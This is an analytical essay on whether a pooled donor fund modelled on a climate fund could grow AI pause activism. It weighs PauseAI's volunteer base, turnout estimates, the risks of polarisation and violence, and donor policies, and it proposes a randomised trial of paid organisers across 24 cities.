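CEF's money achieved the most when it went to people who already knew how to run a disruptive campaign. Just Stop Oil's founders, for example, had led two earlier movements. A few people in AI pause activism have similar experience, including Frieda Lurken, who according to Transformer co-founded Extinction Rebellion and then Pull the Plug. But most of PauseAI's early volunteers were new to campaigning.

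There are also few volunteers to fund. Miller said that about 20 people spent more than three hours a month helping PauseAI UK behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. A fund that spent $4 million a year entirely on monthly stipends of €175 could pay more than 1,700 volunteers (at $1.10 to the euro), so it would probably run out of suitable people long before it ran out of money. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports Holly Elmore of PauseAI US saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", which, if true, would make the people who care most the hardest to recruit.

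An AI takeover is also harder to picture than a flood or a heatwave, which many people have lived through. Da Rui and Fournes accept that much of the public may see AI safety as an abstract cause on behalf of future generations. PauseAI has responded with a campaign about jobs, which it hopes will draw people's attention to the larger risks. In France the campaign produced three simultaneous demonstrations, an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers and a survey that *Le Monde* reported.

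This might bring in more people, but they may not want a pause. One person who attended the February march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. A fund that judged groups by attendance would make this problem worse, because the easiest way to draw a crowd is to talk about whatever already annoys people. CEF's grading of its grantees carries a similar risk, but almost everyone at a climate protest wants lower emissions. People at an AI protest may want different things, such as a treaty or compensation for artists.

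Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this makes a mass movement a mistake. He expects crude messages to capture the movement and bad proposals to confuse the policy debate. Da Rui and Fournes reply that public anger about AI is growing anyway, and that a movement with one clear demand is harder to capture than a crowd without one. They have a point about the anger, since PauseAI can't control whether other groups protest. But a single demand only protects the movement if the people who join support it.

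Polarisation is another worry. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, said the pause movement must avoid becoming partisan in the US as climate change did. CEF would be a bad model for this because its donors include Hollywood figures and its grantees heckle politicians. An AI fund that copied both could put off conservatives who might otherwise support a pause. A bigger movement would also attract richer opponents. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, enough to pay for 25 years of grants at $4 million a year.

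A fund's effect would also depend on where it paid for activism. Companies build the most advanced AI in the US and, to a lesser extent, China, but PauseAI US has only three staff and PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. A fund could easily pay for marches in 30 countries that have little control over the companies. One reader of da Rui and Fournes's article guessed that campaigning in Australia does about a third as much for a treaty as campaigning in the US, though he admitted he had no evidence for the number. Still, turnout in Washington may be worth more to a funder than turnout in a small country, even if it costs more.

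### The danger of one violent act

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 after reports that an activist had made a threat. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The case shows how quickly one person's actions can become a problem for groups that had nothing to do with them. But because it involved only a reported threat, and details were still emerging at the time, it can't show how the public would react if a pause activist hurt someone.

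PauseAI's rule is to publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence and refuse to ally with them. Da Rui and Fournes think the movement could recover from most mistakes, such as gaining a reputation for hating technology, but they call an association with violence "catastrophic" unless the group acts fast. Research on other movements supports their concern, since radicals seem more likely to harm the moderates' cause when they turn violent.

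A pooled fund would add to the danger by giving separate groups a shared funder. PauseAI and Stop AI can truthfully say that they are separate organisations, but if both took the fund's money, a journalist or a congressional committee could easily link them. CEF has had a mild version of this problem, since critics describe very different groups as one network because they share a donor. The fund would also face US officials who now have instructions to investigate the funders of groups that they link to political violence.

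A fund could also reduce the risk. Small volunteer groups often have no procedure for dealing with a member who starts to talk about hurting people. A fund could pay for training and for someone experienced they could call, and it could immediately stop funding a group that failed to respond to such a member. This wouldn't guarantee safety, because someone can attend two meetings, leave and commit violence alone.

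### What $4 million a year could buy

CEF granted $4.1 million in 2025, so a similar fund could realistically grant $4 million a year. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, or $133,000 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. At that cost, $4 million would pay for 30 national groups. If each had a director and a deputy, as PauseAI UK does, they would employ 60 organisers in total. To grant $4 million, the fund would have to raise about $5.1 million if its overheads took the same share of spending as CEF's.

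The number of people each organiser would bring to a protest is unknown. The table shows three assumptions, none of which is a forecast.

| Assumed turnout per organiser | Average protest in each country | Total in 30 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 200 | 6,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The largest recent marches in London and San Francisco drew about 1,400 people in total by the highest counts. The total falls to about 600 if we assume 400 for London and use the lowest San Francisco figure, from Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. A fivefold increase would need 2,400 to 5,600 more people, or 40 to 93 for each organiser. If each organiser brought in 20 people, the protests would grow but stay small. If each brought in 500, AI protest would be a serious movement, though still far smaller than the climate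 movement in 2019.

PauseAI UK offers the best evidence on which assumption is closest. Before Miller began spending most of his time on the group, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 it brought about 150 people to the joint march with Pull the Plug, which is about 100 more, or 50 for each of its two leaders. If the November march drew between 400 and 1,000 people, the gain since Miller's early protests was between 175 and 475 per leader.

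These figures include growth that the news, rather than the two leaders, may have caused. They also come from the city with the most PauseAI members. An organiser starting from nothing in a country with little AI research would probably do worse, so a range of 20 to 100, which includes both failure and success, seems more likely for most of the 60.

The same organisers can get very different turnouts. Stop the AI Race drew hundreds of people to its July march, but only about two dozen came to its September rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work. But PauseAI's sign-ups peaked that same month, so even widespread alarm didn't bring a large crowd to a weekday protest.

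PauseAI already has more than 15 national groups, so some of the money in this scenario would pay for work that volunteers now do free. PauseAI also wouldn't spend $4 million this way. With $3.5 million a year, it would hire five regional organisers, public affairs staff and a content team, pay for its first advertising campaigns and increase its support for national groups roughly tenfold. It would have fewer people in each country than in the scenario, but would give them more help from the centre. Nobody knows which plan would bring more people onto the streets.

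### Disruption or organising?

PauseAI would fail CEF's disruption-only test. PauseAI's leaders use a scheme by the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought a successful movement needs people in four roles:

- Citizens treat the problem as a normal thing to worry about.
- Reformers work inside institutions and draft policy.
- Change agents organise the public.
- Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance.

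PauseAI sees itself as a change agent and thinks that looking like a rebel would damage its credibility. A grant that required disruption would pay it to take on the rebel role it has decided against.

Stop AI would suit a CEF-style fund much better because it favours civil disobedience. Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable might qualify too. The case for backing such groups is that a few determined people can get attention cheaply. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind after a short PauseAI protest frustrated him. He told Transformer that activists put pressure on a company by coming every day and "by actually being annoying". Just Stop Oil's stunts are evidence that being annoying gets attention.

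A fund for disruptive protest could therefore make AI pause activism more famous without making it much larger. That could still be worthwhile. PauseAI US doesn't use civil disobedience, but Elmore expects most of its benefit to come from widening the range of policies that people take seriously, which would make more moderate safety rules easier to pass. A hunger striker might have the same effect. But the obvious first grantee would be Stop AI, which reports linked to the OpenAI lockdown, and PauseAI might refuse money from a fund that also funded Stop AI.

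A fund for organising is the better choice for a donor who wants a larger movement. It would pay people to run local groups, train volunteers and keep in touch with newcomers, and would measure success by how many newcomers stay. Anyone who also wants to fund disruption should probably do it through a separate organisation with its own board and donors. The two kinds of group may help each other, as Moyer thought, but they can do so with separate finances.

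### How should an organising fund work?

Most of CEF's grantees have received money in only one of the last four years. This suits a campaign that wants to launch with a burst of protest, but it would work badly for local organising, because strangers take months to become a group and an organiser with a one-year contract will start looking for another job before the year is over. Two-year grants would be better, with the second year's money depending on whether volunteers had stayed. A funder who thinks two years is too long, because they expect dangerous AI very soon, could spend more in the first year, but that wouldn't make people get to know each other much faster.

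The fund would also need several donors. If one donor provided half the money and then withdrew, all 30 groups could lose their staff at once. PauseAI has already seen the danger of depending on a single grant. The fund could cap each donor's contribution at 20% of a year's budget. It could also match whatever groups raise from their own members, which would reward those with paying members, such as PauseAI France.

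Finding new donors would also matter because, if the money came from people who already fund AI safety research, the protest movement might grow at the expense of that research. CEF found many of its donors in Hollywood, and writers there have gone on strike over the use of AI. Some of them might support a pause even if they have never given to AI safety.

The hardest question is whether to accept money from the AI industry. Many of the people who worry most about AI have become rich by building it. A donor with shares in one company might want protesters to target a rival, and a group that took the money would look compromised even if the donor asked for nothing. Refusing all industry money would best protect the movement's reputation but could leave the fund with very little. PauseAI UK says much of the money available to it comes only on condition of anonymity.

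As a compromise, PauseAI UK asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 where the money comes from and whether they have major financial interests in AI. Its board then decides whether to accept the gift. Most board members have never been paid by PauseAI. The group returns the gift if the donor tries to influence its strategy. A larger fund could go further by refusing money from AI companies and publishing how much of its income comes from their staff. This would let the public see how much the fund depended on the industry while donors stayed anonymous.

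The fund should require more than a promise of nonviolence on an application form. Each group could name someone responsible for reporting threats, train its organisers to respond to them and agree in advance to expel anyone who advocates violence. A fund for organising could also decline to support illegal protest. This would exclude brave and effective people, but it would make the fund easier to defend to regulators and match PauseAI's own rules.

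### Would CEF's data-centre campaigns help?

The climate movement and AI pause activism already overlap, though CEF's 2026 campaigns against fossil-fuelled data centres aren't intended to support a pause. Irreplaceable lists the Campus Climate Network, which is a team in CEF's Incubator, and New York Communities for Change, which is a CEF grantee, among the partners for its "Freeze AI Now" walkout in October. CEF's money may therefore have helped to train or employ some of the walkout's organisers, although there is no evidence that it paid for the event.

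Data-centre campaigns could help the pause movement by giving it a local issue. A planned data centre would make noise in a particular place, and the local council can reject it. People who would never march about extinction may go to a meeting about their electricity bills, where they might meet someone who worries about both. If enough councils rejected data centres, AI companies would also find it harder to get the computing power they need to train larger models.

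But the demands are different. A pause activist would still object to a data centre that ran entirely on solar power. A company that loses one planning fight can also build somewhere else, so a local victory may not slow AI development. And the argument can depend on facts that the two sides dispute. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, gave the water use of data centres as an example.

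There is also a risk to reputation. Da Rui and Fournes say parts of the industry are trying to portray data-centre opponents as saboteurs or foreign agents, and some members of Congress already suspect Chinese funding. PauseAI tries to stay out of the dispute. Its Australian volunteers answer questions about data centres factually, then return to the risk of extinction.

CEF's campaigns will probably bring more people to AI protests but do less for the demand for a pause. An inexpensive way to test this would be to ask people at data-centre protests whether they would still object if the electricity were clean. If most said no, a pause fund shouldn't count them as potential members. CEF's campaigns might also hire some of the few experienced organisers whom pause groups need.

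### A trial that could answer the question

Nobody appears to have tested whether paid organisers increase turnout at AI protests. The closest study is one that Social Change Lab proposed on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects. The Lab asked for $52,750, mostly to find out which AI harms make people in Britain and the US willing to act. Participants would read about risks such as job losses, surveillance or extinction, and researchers would measure whether they then signed a petition or joined a group. The Lab warns that messages that work in a survey may fail outside it. CEF is among the Lab's recent funders, so some climate money already supports research on AI protest.

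A trial of organisers would cost more but give a more direct answer. A fund could choose 24 cities that already have a few pause volunteers and group them into eight sets of three, matched on population, number of students and past attendance. It would have to exclude London and San Francisco because no other cities are similar enough to them.

One city in each set, chosen at random, would get a paid organiser immediately. The second would get one after six months and the third after a year. All 24 cities would hold protests on the same dates with the same posters. In the first six months, researchers could compare eight cities that had an organiser with 16 that didn't. Because every city would eventually get an organiser, volunteers in the later cities would have a reason to stay involved.

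This design deals with the main problem in the evidence from London, where the group hired staff while AI was becoming more frightening. A shocking news story would reach all 24 cities at about the same time. If the cities with organisers still grew faster, the organisers would be the most likely reason.

The researchers would have to do their own counting. The highest count of the July march in San Francisco was about twice the lowest. In London in February, PauseAI's figure was for the busiest moment, while Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day. Two people who don't work for the organisers could count the crowd from photographs taken at an agreed time. They could also ask a sample of protesters for their postcode, to check whether a city's turnout was higher because people had travelled from a city without an organiser.

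Retention matters as much as attendance, so the trial should record how many first-time protesters come to another event within six months and how many later run one. PauseAI's plan depends on organisers who train other organisers, so if nobody in a city can take over from the paid organiser, the plan isn't working there. Researchers should also check which groups still meet six months after the grants end.

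At an assumed $60,000 a year per organiser, 18 months of staggered grants would cost $1.44 million. Another $10,000 per city for events and $200,000 for counting and analysis would bring the total to about $1.9 million, less than half of one year's grants in the scenario above. With only 24 cities, the trial would miss small effects, but a donor who wants a much larger movement is looking for a large effect. The fund could decide in advance what would count as success. It would have good reason to expand if each organiser added at least 90 people, and it should spend its money on something else if each added fewer than 40.

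The trial might also test PauseAI's claim that groups have to exist before a crisis. If an AI accident alarmed the public in the first year, some cities would already have an organiser and a trained group, while others would have only a few volunteers. PauseAI predicts that the prepared cities would turn far more of that alarm into protest.
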